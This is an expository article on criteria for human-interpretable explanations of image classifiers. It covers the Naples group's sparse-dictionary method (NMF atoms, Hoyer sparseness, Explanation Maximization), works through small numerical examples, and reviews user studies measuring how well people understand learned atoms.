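# Criteria for humanly interpretable explanations of classifiers: understandable atoms, locality and compactness

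## The three criteria and the problem they answer

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Many classifiers learn to do this from examples, but what they learn is usually a large set of numbers that doesn't show people why a particular image was assigned to a particular class. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) look for ways to explain these decisions in terms people can follow. In April 2019, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues proposed three criteria for such explanations in *Explaining classification systems using sparse dictionaries*. The explanation should consist of elements that the person asking easily understands, the elements should represent local properties of the input, and there should be few of them.

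### What a prototype and a heat map leave to the person

In the authors' example, a classifier labels a picture "fox" and a person asks why. One established reply is to show a prototype, an image that stands for the whole class. Researchers often produce it by activation maximisation, which searches for the input that most strongly activates some part of a network. The reply then amounts to "because it looks like this", and the person must work out alone which parts of the prototype correspond to which parts of the picture. If the classifier relied on the tail, the prototype would not show this.

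Layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the best-known techniques for making heat maps, carries the classifier's output backwards through the network and gives every pixel a number for its contribution. Laid over the picture, the numbers might form a bright patch on the fox's head, so the person knows where to look. But a pixel means nothing by itself, and the patch doesn't show whether the classifier responded to pointed ears, a narrow muzzle, orange fur or all of these together.

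*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives two real examples. The heat map for a picture classified as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether their colour or shape was decisive, or how much they counted compared with the feathers. For other birds, too, the maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body. The second example is a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The heat maps highlighted the eye region for three people whom the network had put in three different age groups. When the researchers looked up what the relevant units inside the network respond to, they found that it had relied on different features in each case, which the maps had not shown: large irises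 and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the person over sixty.

Later researchers still make the same complaint. *CE-FAM* (2025) notes that users must interpret the highlighted regions themselves, and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) says that many methods of this kind struggle to link pixels to meaningful concepts. Both papers propose a replacement, so the researchers have some reason to make the old method look bad, and the examples of the woodpecker and the three pairs of eyes are harder to dismiss.

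Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods*, sort explanations by the size of their units. A prototype is high-level because its unit is an entire image, and a heat map is low-level because its unit is the pixel. A middle-level explanation uses the parts that people notice when they look at an image, such as a fox's tail, nose and ears. On this analysis, prototypes and heat maps share a defect because both leave people to find the middle-level parts they need on their own, either by breaking down a whole image or by combining pixels. The paper proposes providing these parts directly.

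### Classifier, interrogator and mediator

The Naples papers describe three parties. The classifier, called the Oracle, gives the answer. The interrogator, typically a human, can see the input and the answer, and asks why the input led to that answer. The interrogator may also ask a contrastive question, such as why a picture was classified as a fox and not as a cat. The mediator, a separate system, builds the explanation and gives it to the interrogator.

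Mediators differ in how much access they have to the classifier. Some treat it as a black box, only giving it inputs and observing its outputs. Researchers call these methods model-agnostic, and their advantage is that a mediator built for one classifier transfers easily to another. Other mediators have access to the classifier's internal operations, which layer-wise relevance propagation needs to trace the output back through the network layer by layer.

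The 2019 mediator has access only to the classifier's inputs and outputs. It composes new images from its own stock of elements, submits them to the classifier and uses the resulting class probabilities to decide which elements to keep. The paper calls the results "hypotheses" about which elements are likely to have influenced the answer. The term is suitably cautious, because the mediator can only infer what happened inside the classifier.

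### Dictionaries, atoms and coefficients

The mediator's stock of elements is a dictionary. Each element in it is an atom, which for image classifiers is itself an image, for instance of a sleeve or a curved stroke. A coefficient is the number that fixes how much of an atom goes into composing a given input. With invented numbers:

picture of a T-shirt ≈ 0.9 × (body of a shirt) + 0.6 × (pair of short sleeves) + 0 × (pair of trouser legs)

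In symbols this is $x \approx h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots + h_k v_k$, where $x$ is the picture written as a list of pixel values, the $v$'s are the $k$ atoms of the dictionary and the $h$'s are their coefficients. An atom with coefficient zero takes no part. The mediator shows the interrogator the atoms with the largest coefficients, and these few small pictures are the explanation. (An algorithm learns the atoms from a collection of images beforehand; nobody draws them.)

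This arrangement fixes the problem with prototypes. The mediator must be able to compose both the prototype and the input from the same atoms. If a tail atom has a large coefficient in both, the person can see which part of the prototype corresponds to which part of the input.

Middle-level parts can come from the picture itself as well as from a dictionary. LIME, a popular method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, divides the picture into patches called superpixels and estimates which patches mattered to the answer. Superpixels are bigger than pixels and often easier to recognise. But LIME divides each picture separately, whereas a dictionary stays the same for every picture. Two fox pictures therefore have no patches in common, and Apicella and colleagues object that this makes explanations hard to compare.

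### The criteria and their status

With these terms in hand, the 2019 paper's three conditions are as follows.

1. The explanation uses a dictionary whose atoms an interrogator easily understands (understandability).
2. The atoms represent "local properties" of the input (locality).
3. The explanation contains few atoms (compactness).

The fox example shows why each condition is needed. Understandability excludes single pixels, which nobody can interpret individually. Locality excludes an atom that depicts a complete fox, which might be easy to understand but would take the person back to the explanation "because it looks like this". Compactness is needed because a mediator could satisfy the other two conditions and still produce two hundred clear, local fragments of the fox, from which the person would learn very little.

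The 2020 paper follows Gilpin and colleagues, and Miller's survey of social science research on explanation, in treating an explanation as humanly understandable when it uses a few elements from a dictionary of items that are meaningful to the user. This description includes compactness and understandability but not locality. Locality appears a little later, as a property that atoms learned by these methods often have, because they highlight local aspects of the data. It was a condition on explanations in 2019, but here it is more like a reason to expect that the atoms will be meaningful. As a result, an explanation built from easily understood atoms that are not local fails the 2019 criteria but may well meet the 2020 description.

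The 2019 paper calls the three conditions "qualitative properties" and sets no thresholds for them. It does not specify how many atoms count as few, how much of the image an atom can cover and still be local, or how to test whether a person understands an atom easily. The authors present the conditions as what they want from an explanation and do not derive them from an experiment. Their claim that a particular algorithm meets these conditions is separate, so a reader can accept the criteria and still doubt the algorithm. A reader can also accept that the algorithm produces few, local atoms but doubt that people who see them understand them. The paper includes a plan to test the explanations with people, but no results from such a test.

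The first condition also mentions a person, so whether an explanation meets it depends on who is asking. Apicella and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that what one person understands another may not. They call the idea of an understandable atom imprecise and subjective, and concede that the lack of a standard criterion for it limits their approach and every other explanation method proposed up to then. One dictionary is unlikely to suit everyone who might ask for an explanation. *Sparse dictionaries for the explanation of classification systems*, a workshop paper by Apicella and colleagues (2019), lists end users, data protection officers and other stakeholders, and bases their claim to an explanation on the dignity, autonomy and legitimate interests of people subject to automatic decisions.

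Weld and Bansal (2018) argued in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that the ideal explanation differs from person to person, partly because people have different alternatives in mind. Someone who asks why a picture shows an indigo bunting may be wondering why it is not a chickadee, and then the blue colour is a good answer. If they are wondering why it is not a pair of denim trousers, the colour doesn't help, and the answer should point to the wings and beak. To allow for such differences, the Naples group's longer-term aim, stated in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2021), is a method that lets users select the kind of feature that suits their background knowledge and goals.

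### Two demands the criteria do not make

An explanation can satisfy all three criteria and still be false. Suppose that a classifier had learned to answer "fox" whenever it detected snow, because most foxes in its training pictures stood in snow, and that the mediator's dictionary held only parts of animals. The mediator could then return a tail, two ears and a nose, which would meet all three criteria even though the classifier had relied on the snow. The criteria don't test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reports what actually determined the answer. The Naples group came to see this as a weakness of its own method. In *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2020) concede that explanations drawn only from inputs and outputs may miss the causal relationships behind the answer, and they turn to a mediator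 with access to the inside of the classifier.

An explanation can be understandable without being useful to the person who asked for it. A rejected loan applicant, a case the 2019 paper mentions, might understand every element of an explanation and still not know what to change before applying again. Such an explanation would fall short of the standard Weld and Bansal propose, under which a system is intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to some feature will change the output. They also ask whether an explanation is meant to get people to accept the computer's conclusion or to teach them what is most likely true, and a short list of familiar parts could serve either purpose.

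### The authors and what they expected

Andrea Apicella, Francesco Isgrò, Roberto Prevete, A. Sorrentino and Guglielmo Tamburrini were all in the department of electrical engineering and information technology at the University of Naples Federico II. Tamburrini coordinated an early European project on the ethics of robotics, and the Nexa research centre in Turin describes him as a retired professor of philosophy of science and technology. The group presented the criteria at ESANN, a European conference on neural networks, in Bruges. Their paper was one of six in a session on the social consequences of machine learning. In their introduction to the session, *Societal Issues in Machine Learning*, Bacciu, Biggio and colleagues connect the topic to the European data protection rules in force since May 2018. They interpret these rules as giving citizens a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

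The authors expected that any technique meeting the same criteria could replace the dictionary method they used, and in October 2020 the group switched to a different technique. Outside Naples, dictionaries became a standard way of describing how to extract concepts, that is, human-nameable properties such as "wheel", from a network. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recasts every concept-extraction method of the time as a form of dictionary learning. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe most methods that work without human labels in much the same way, and show that these differ only in the constraints they place on atoms and coefficients. One of these methods allows each item a single atom. Sparse autoencoders, currently a much-studied variety, allow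 at most a fixed number, so they enforce compactness with a built-in threshold.

This should not count as the 2019 expectation coming true, because the newer dictionaries decompose the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce while processing the picture) rather than the picture itself. An atom is a direction among those numbers. It need not correspond to any one part of the image, and nobody can understand it by looking at it. Rocchi and colleagues note that for vision networks, the standard way to give such an atom a meaning is still to have people annotate it.

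## How the criteria were turned into an algorithm

Apicella and colleagues divided their method into two stages. The first runs once, before the mediator submits any pictures to the classifier. In this stage, an algorithm learns a dictionary from a collection of images. The second stage runs whenever an interrogator asks about a particular image. The mediator searches for the coefficients that will make up the explanation, testing candidates on the classifier as it goes. Understandability and locality depend mainly on the first stage, and compactness mainly on the second.

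### A dictionary that can only add

The learning algorithm is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Write each training picture as a column of pixel values and set the columns side by side in a large table $X$. For pictures of 28 × 28 pixels, $X$ has 784 rows and one column per picture. NMF looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to $X$:

$$X \approx VH, \qquad V \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

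Each column of $V$ is an atom, and each column of $H$ holds the coefficients of one picture. The researcher chooses the number of atoms. The algorithm then fills $V$ and $H$ with random positive numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between $X$ and $VH$. It can get stuck at a solution that small adjustments no longer improve, so a different random start may produce a different dictionary.

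Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, also composes pictures from a fixed set of elements, but it allows negative numbers. It could compose a T-shirt as a jumper minus the lower half of the sleeves. An interrogator shown the jumper would then see long sleeves in the explanation of a picture that has none. In NMF, atoms cannot cancel each other, so if an atom has a bright pixel and a positive coefficient, that pixel is also bright in the composed picture.

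Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, justifies non-negativity on the grounds that many measured quantities cannot be negative and that parts generally combine into a whole by addition. Apicella and colleagues went further in 2020 and wrote that non-negativity "guarantees an improved human understanding". That is too strong, because although the constraint guarantees that the atoms add up, whether they look like parts also depends on the images. People also notice things in a picture that could not be added to it as pieces. In 2021 Apicella and colleagues mentioned shape, viewpoint and thickness as properties an explanation might use, and criticised their dictionary method for not generalising to different types of property.

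*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence from an experiment with 157 people, although the method factorized a network's internal activations, not pixels. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates, each illustrated with example images. Guessing would give 20% correct. Across three combinations of network and image collection, participants were right 74%, 63% and 81% of the time with concepts from NMF, against 38%, 40% and 57% with concepts from PCA.

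Concepts from clustering, which puts each item in a single group and subtracts nothing, scored 66%, 45% and 79%. Only the second score was significantly worse than NMF's. The results are a good reason to avoid PCA for this purpose. They are weaker evidence that addition itself helps, because PCA also differs from NMF in other ways, such as measuring everything from an average.

### Hoyer's sparseness

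NMF often produces atoms that cover few pixels, but as a side effect that the researcher cannot control. Hoyer's contribution was a way to set the degree of concentration in advance. He measures the sparseness of a list of $n$ numbers as

$$\text{sparseness}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares. The result is 0 when all the numbers are equal in size and 1 when only one of them is not zero. For lists of four numbers, $\sqrt{n}$ is 2 and the denominator is 1:

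| List | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.162 | 2 − 1.265 = 0.735 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

To get a feeling for the scale, take an atom of 784 pixels in which some pixels are equally bright and the rest are black. A sparseness of 0.8 then means about 41 bright pixels, 0.6 means about 139, and 0.1 means about 640, which is most of the picture. (The formula ignores where the bright pixels are, so 41 scattered dots score the same as a compact stroke.)

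After each adjustment, Hoyer's algorithm enforces the chosen sparseness by projection, replacing the list with the nearest non-negative list that has the required $L_1$ and $L_2$. The researcher can impose this on the atoms, the coefficients, both or neither. For coefficients, the constraint applies to one atom's coefficients across all the training pictures, so each atom appears in few pictures. This doesn't guarantee that each picture uses few atoms, which compactness requires. The mediator has to ensure that later, when it processes a single picture.

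Hoyer's measure of sparseness has five of the six properties that *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) says such a measure should have. It lacks the other because its value changes when a list is repeated. For example, (1, 0) scores 1, but (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0.586. The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, has all six. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) still uses Hoyer's formula because multiplying a whole list by a constant leaves its sparseness unchanged, though it acknowledges that the formula arguably measures skewness.

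The one failure matters mainly when the size of the dictionary changes, because the lists then differ in length. A sparseness of 0.8 corresponds to about 13 equally weighted atoms with 200 coefficients, but to about three with 25.

### Explanation Maximization

The second stage, which the authors call Explanation Maximization, is a modified form of activation maximisation. It searches through possible coefficients where the original technique searches through possible images, and so can only propose pictures that the dictionary can compose. In the version that Apicella and colleagues published in 2019, it looks for the coefficients $h$ that achieve

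$$\max_{h \ge 0}\; \log \Pr(\hat{c} \mid Vh) \;-\; \lambda_1 \lVert Vh - x \rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda_2 S(h)$$

Here $x$ is the picture the interrogator asked about, $\hat{c}$ is the class the classifier gave it, and $Vh$ is the picture composed from the atoms. $S$ measures sparseness. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to $\hat{c}$ when it receives the composed picture. It serves none of the three criteria, but it is needed for the result to answer the question. Without it, the mediator would only describe the picture in few atoms, and would return the same description whatever the classifier had answered.

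The second term subtracts the distance between the composed picture and the real one, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. This relates to locality, which requires local properties *of the input*. Without this term, the mediator could compose an ideal fox and explain that instead. Locality also requires each atom to cover only a small area, which the dictionary has to ensure.

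The third term promotes compactness by raising the score when the weight lies on few atoms. No term promotes understandability. For that, the method relies on the condition $h \ge 0$, which keeps the composition additive, and on the dictionary containing atoms that people can recognise.

In the 2020 paper, the distance term has a plus sign in both the equations and the algorithm listing. This would favour pictures as unlike the input as possible. The text describes a search for something similar to the input, so the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, and the formula above keeps the minus sign used in 2019.

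The mediator searches by gradient ascent. Starting from random coefficients, it composes a picture, calculates how small changes to the coefficients would affect the score, adjusts them to raise it, and repeats. A mediator with access only to inputs and outputs could estimate these effects by slightly changing one coefficient at a time and resubmitting the picture, which takes about 200 submissions per step with 200 atoms. The 2019 paper refers only to "a standard gradient ascent technique" and does not explain how the mediator obtains the gradient.

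### A four-pixel example

A picture of four pixels is small enough to follow by hand. Let the input be $x = (1, 1, 0, 1)$, and let the dictionary hold three atoms:

- atom 1 = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- atom 2 = (0, 0, 0, 1)
- atom 3 = (1, 0, 1, 0)

Suppose the classifier uses only the last two pixels. The probability it assigns to the class in question is $\sigma(2x_4 - 2x_3)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A bright fourth pixel raises this probability and a bright third pixel lowers it.

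We can first compare two candidates without the sparseness term. The coefficients (1, 1, 0) reproduce the input exactly. The coefficients (1, 2, 0) use twice as much of atom 2, which makes the fourth pixel twice as bright as in the input.

| Coefficients | Composed picture | Probability | Log probability | Distance | Score at $\lambda_1 = 0.05$ | Score at $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
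| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.881 | −0.127 | 0 | −0.127 | **−0.127** |
| (1, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 2) | 0.982 | −0.018 | 1 | **−0.068** | −0.218 |

The lower weight favors the exaggerated picture, which tells the interrogator that atom 2 matters twice as much as atom 1. The higher weight favors the faithful copy, which shows the two atoms as equally important. The preference switches at a weight of about 0.109. The classifier and the input are the same in both cases, so the explanations differ only because of the weight, which the mediator's designer chose.

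A full search would return values in between, with an atom 2 coefficient of about 1.83 at the lower weight and 1.10 at the higher one. Above a weight of about 0.24, it would return the exact copy. With the plus sign from 2020, there would be no best answer, because the score would rise without limit as the fourth pixel got brighter.

The classifier ignores the two pixels that atom 1 covers, but atom 1 still has a coefficient of 1 in both rows. Only the distance term keeps it in the explanation. A large coefficient therefore does not by itself show that the classifier used the atom.

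The sparseness term can now be restored, with Hoyer's formula as $S$. The formula measures how unevenly the weight is spread and doesn't count atoms, so it gives 0.434 for (1, 1, 0) and 0.533 for (1, 2, 0), although both use two atoms. The coefficients (0, 1, 0), which drop atom 1, have a sparseness of 1. With $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.8$, the scores are 0.220 for (1, 1, 0), 0.208 for (1, 2, 0) and 0.390 for (0, 1, 0). Since (0, 1, 0) scores highest, the explanation shrinks to the one atom that the classifier responded to. With $\lambda_2$ below about 0.5, the explanation would have kept atom 1.

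A rule introduced in 2020 spares the user from choosing the weights by hand. The mediator raises $\lambda_1$ by 1% if the score has changed noticeably since the previous step and lowers it by 1% if the score has barely changed, then sets $\lambda_2$ to $1 - \lambda_1$. In the algorithm's listing, the mediator passes $\lambda_2$ to Hoyer's projection, apparently as the degree of sparseness that the coefficients must have, rather than using it as a weight in the score. Giving resemblance more weight therefore lowers the sparseness required of an explanation.

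This removes the manual search, but someone must still set the starting value, the 1% step and the threshold for a noticeable change. The rule as printed also puts no upper limit on $\lambda_1$. Starting from 0.5, seventy increases in a row would take it past 1 and make $\lambda_2$ negative, and a negative sparseness target is meaningless.

### Why a 4 and not a 9?

The right answer to a why-question depends on the alternative the person asking has in mind, as with the indigo bunting and the chickadee. Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), calls this alternative the foil.

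To produce contrastive explanations, the 2020 mediator runs Explanation Maximization twice on the same input. The first run uses the class the classifier chose. The second uses the foil, and searches for coefficients that keep the composed picture close to the input but push the classifier towards that class. The interrogator then compares the two sets of atoms.

In the paper's example, the classifier has correctly labelled a handwritten 4. The first run returns several atoms that form a crossing of a horizontal and a vertical line. The second run, with 9 as the foil, returns a more varied set, including a horizontal line at the top that would help close the upper part of the figure into a circle. The explanation for why the image is a 4 and not a 9 is then that it lacks this closed circle.

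The four-pixel case works the same way. Suppose the foil is the only other class, so a bright third pixel now counts in the foil's favour. At $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ and without the sparseness term, the exact copy (1, 1, 0) scores −2.127, and the coefficients (½, 0, 1) score −0.443. Atom 2 is replaced by atom 3, which has a bright third pixel that the input lacks. A contrastive explanation can therefore contain atoms that don't match anything in the picture, and the interrogator has to read them as a list of what is absent.

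Some foils make the comparison easier than others. With a T-shirt and a jumper, the paper points to short sleeves in one set and long sleeves in the other. With a sneaker and a sandal, the leading atoms are the same in both sets and only their order differs. With a boot and a jumper, the sets share no atoms. The paper correctly concludes that the two objects are very different, but the interrogator presumably knew that already.

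More recent methods do part of the comparison for the interrogator. Given a picture of a teapot, the method in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) finds the most similar picture of a vase and deletes every concept that occurs in both. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, also start from an NMF dictionary, but one learned from a network's activations. They divide the difference between the network's scores for the two classes among the concepts. Each concept gets a positive number if it favours the chosen class and a negative one if it favours the foil.

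One example is a network that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. One concept from the beagle dictionary counted strongly towards foxhound, and another that was important for recognising beagles in general did little to separate the two breeds. Comparing a list of atoms for each breed would not show this, because an atom in both lists might favour either class or neither.

In the 2020 algorithm, the mediator chooses as foils the classes that the classifier ranked just below its prediction, but the person may have been thinking of something else. The experiments in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) suggest that people who answer a why-question work out the foil by social inference, reasoning about which alternative the questioner probably had in mind. The mediator cannot do this, but the interrogator could name the foil, and the method would work unchanged.

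### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

The classifier was LeNet-5, a small neural network originally built to read digits. It was trained separately on two collections of 28 × 28 greyscale images, each with ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It correctly classified 98.86% of the test images in MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, and 91.43% in Fashion-MNIST, which consists of clothes, shoes and bags. Both collections are easy by the standards of the field, and the paper names the much larger ImageNet as a next step.

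They learned dictionaries of 200 atoms, guided by PCA, which had shown that about 100 components account for 95% of the variation in the images. They tried sparseness values between 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the dictionaries with a good balance between sparseness and accurate reconstruction.

In 2019 a single dictionary was used for all ten digits, but the clothes were too varied for this, so the authors learned a separate dictionary for each class. A dictionary learned only from sandals can only return pieces of sandals, whatever the classifier responded to, though the authors saw no problem in restricting dictionaries to one class. For the clothes they also imposed sparseness on either the atoms or the coefficients, but not both, because the combination had produced poor atoms.

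An explanation in the 2020 paper consists of the five atoms with the largest coefficients, shown next to their weighted sum. According to the paper, the atoms for a 4 show a central horizontal line and a vertical one, and those for a 5 show the curve on the right and the straight line at the top. The atoms for a jumper show long sleeves and the body of the garment, and those for trousers show a pair of legs. But for a sneaker, they show "a shoe shape". An atom that shows nearly the whole object is hard to count as local, and it leaves the interrogator with an explanation close to "because it looks like this".

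As a control, the authors repeated the experiment with dictionaries of very low sparseness, 0.1. For the digits, no coefficient stood out from the rest, so there was no good basis for picking five atoms. For the clothes, they found the results difficult to interpret. This supports choosing sparse dictionaries over very diffuse ones, but it doesn't show that 0.6 to 0.8 is the best range, since the papers report no results between 0.1 and 0.6.

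The 2020 paper also deals with atoms that are nearly alike. If a dictionary holds several versions of the same sleeve, the search may divide the weight among them, making the sleeve look less important than it is. The authors grouped the 200 atoms into 25 clusters by their pixel-by-pixel distance and kept only the most central atom of each cluster. In explanations generated for ten random inputs, the average distance between atoms in the same explanation rose from 2.3 ± 0.1 with the full dictionary to 2.8 ± 0.2 with the reduced one.

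One would expect an increase of about a fifth from a procedure that discards near-duplicates. The figure does not show whether 25 atoms can still reconstruct the pictures accurately, which the paper lists first among the qualities of a good dictionary, or whether anyone found the new explanations clearer.

None of these results was tested in a user study. The authors looked at the atoms, described what they saw and judged it interpretable. They knew the method, the input and the classifier's answer, so they could see a "neck" or a "heel" in a grey smudge where someone else might not. They also showed only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, although one of their aims was to help people who believe a system has misclassified them. The 2020 paper does not report the user test they planned in 2019, and its only numerical assessment of the explanations is the distances between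 atoms.

Later in 2020 Apicella and colleagues compared Explanation Maximization with its successor on photographs of faces showing different emotions, and the older method did worse. They found its atoms "more confused and less clear", whereas the new method picked out open mouths and smiles. This was again their own impression, and they were by then proposing the replacement. They also ran a numerical test, overwriting the highest-ranked parts of each picture with random pixels and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. It fell further when the new method ranked the parts. They attributed the older method's weaker results to its lack of access to the inside of the classifier and to its many settings, which can affect how reliable its results are.

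## When an atom is easily understood

The first criterion requires atoms that the interrogator easily understands. In 2020 Apicella and colleagues knew of no procedure that reliably builds dictionaries of such atoms. Their "more modest goal" was to show experimentally that a standard algorithm produces understandable atoms, which they tested by looking at the atoms. They identified one way for an atom to fail, which is that it breaks up into scattered points if the designer demands too much sparseness. But looking at atoms yields only an impression of clarity, which gives other researchers nothing to measure. In later studies, researchers ask people to do something with an atom and count how often they succeed. What they count varies because "understand" can refer to several abilities.

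### Four abilities

A person who understands an atom may be able to

- notice what several images containing the atom have in common (recognition),
- put this into words (naming),
- choose the same words as other people (agreement),
- tell whether a new image contains the atom (detection).

For an atom that stands for wheels, nearly everyone has all four abilities. For other atoms, people may have only some of them. For example, lychee skin and the surface of a basketball have a similar pebbled texture. Most people would see the similarity at once and could sort new pictures by it. But if asked to name it, one might say "bumpy", another "leathery", and a third might find no word. These people have recognition and detection but not naming or agreement.

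People can also know an atom's name without being able to recognise it in an image. Radiologists use the name "ground-glass opacity" for a hazy patch on a lung scan through which the blood vessels remain visible, and they can recognise one on a new scan. Their patients can quickly learn to use the same name, but most would still see only grey lungs. An explanation that contains this atom therefore meets the first criterion for radiologists but not for most patients.

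A name can also be too broad to help. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) give the example of "organism", which may describe a group of images accurately but probably fits other groups too. People could all agree on this name and still be unable to tell which new images belong to the group.

Researchers disagree about whether an atom must be nameable to be understood. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) question the common assumption that an interpretable atom must have a meaning that fits into a few words. They call an atom interpretable if a person grasps its meaning intuitively and can therefore separate examples that activate it from examples that don't. The lychee texture would meet this criterion. The criterion seems right for a mediator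 that shows the interrogator pictures, as the Naples mediator does, but less convincing when someone has to write the explanation down, for instance in a letter to a rejected loan applicant.

Some purposes don't require understanding each atom individually. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) extracted 512 atoms from a neural network that locates runways for landing aircraft. They separated atoms that track the runway from atoms that track incidental features such as haze by checking whether each atom behaved the same way across four sources of images. They looked at a selection to confirm the result but did not have to name any. This may be enough for an engineer certifying the system, but a pilot who asks why it misplaced a runway probably needs more.

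### The matching test

In a matching test, participants study reference images that share a pattern and then choose which of two new images also has it. Someone who guesses will be right half the time. Participants have to recognize and detect the pattern but not describe it, so they could get a perfect score on the lychee texture.

How well people seem to understand an atom depends on the wrong option they are offered in the test. Laina and colleagues used groups of images that two neural networks had formed without human labels. When the wrong image came at random from outside the group, participants were right at least 94% of the time for almost all groups. This included many groups that matched no single category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so people can learn groups that the collection has no name for. When the wrong image came from the most similar other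 group, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. Participants had presumably grasped roughly what the images showed, but not how they differed from those in the most similar group.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues used a matching test to compare atoms with single neurons. Researchers had often treated neurons, the individual units inside a network, as the natural units of explanation. However, one neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns. Dictionary learning is supposed to separate these patterns, but few people had checked with human participants whether it does.

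The researchers recruited 481 people for three online experiments. They chose 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they applied NMF to its layer's activations on the 300 images that activated the neuron most, which produced ten atoms. They paired the neuron with the atom that was most often the strongest across those images. The chosen atoms influenced the classifier's output about as much as the neurons did in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG16.

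Each participant saw either neurons or atoms, and completed 40 trials after nine practice trials. Nine reference images on the right of the screen strongly activated the neuron or atom, and nine on the left barely activated it. The participant had to pick which of the two query images in between shared a pattern with the images on the right. The researchers analysed data from 392 participants, after excluding people who failed the practice or the attention checks, or who took an unusual amount of time.

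| Experiment | Participants analysed | Correct with atoms | Correct with neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet50 | 133 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II: ResNet50, semantic shortcut controlled | 130 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III: VGG16, semantic shortcut controlled | 129 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

All three differences are statistically significant, and the margins of error are about 1.5 percentage points.

The second experiment was necessary because participants could sometimes solve a trial without recognising the pattern. In one trial from the first experiment, the images on the left showed monkeys. Participants only had to notice this and choose the query image without a monkey. Colin and colleagues themselves found it hard to say what the images on the right had in common. The problem arises whenever a pattern belongs to one kind of object. If a neuron responds to fish scales, the images on the right will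 show fish and those on the left perhaps dogs, so a participant only needs to tell a fish from a dog.

To block this shortcut, the researchers looked up the categories of the images on the right and searched for nine weakly activating images from the same categories. If they found too few, they moved to broader categories, up to four times. They found enough images for all but one of the units, which they dropped. But when they looked through the resulting trials, they judged that they had achieved "only partial success". This was partly because they had only 400 weakly activating images to choose from, and after several steps a matching category might be as broad as "animal". For some patterns, the control is also impossible in principle. If every fish has scales, for example, there are no pictures of fish without them to put on the left.

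With the control in place, atoms' lead over neurons on ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. This suggests that the shortcut had helped people mainly with the neurons, though the two experiments had different participants and some of the change may be chance.

Guessing alone gives 50% accuracy, so these percentages overstate how often participants recognised the pattern. If participants always answer correctly when they recognise the pattern and guess otherwise, accuracy is $a = r + (1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the share of trials with recognition, so $r = 2a - 1$. In the second experiment, this gives recognition in 70% of the trials with atoms and 52% of those with neurons. The advantage of atoms is substantial, but participants still failed to recognise the pattern in about 30% of the trials with atoms, even though the images were chosen to show it as clearly as possible.

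Atoms from the later layers of the networks were easier to recognise than those from early layers, but depth made no clear difference for neurons. ResNet50's atoms were also significantly easier to understand than the other classifier's, while the two classifiers' neurons were equally easy to understand.

These results support the dictionary approach in general more than the 2019 method in particular, because these atoms come from a network's activations and participants could only infer them from photographs. Also, a mediator would normally use one dictionary for a whole layer or class, whereas the researchers learned a separate one around each neuron and suggested whole-layer dictionaries for future research.

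### The odd-one-out test

In an odd-one-out test, participants see several items that share a pattern and one intruder that lacks it. With five items, random guessing is correct 20% of the time. Participants get no separate reference images, so they have to find the pattern and the exception at the same time.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, combined this test with two others in a study of 72 people, comparing their image classifier, LCBM, with an earlier one, BotCL. Both classifiers learn concepts during training and base their answers on them, so neither needs a separate mediator. Each participant answered 18 questions, half about each classifier. Some questions asked for the intruder among five images. Others showed four images of a concept, such as coral, and asked which further image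 belonged with them. The rest asked participants to name a concept in one or two words. Participants could answer "none" in the first two tasks, which counted as a mistake, and "no pattern" in the naming task.

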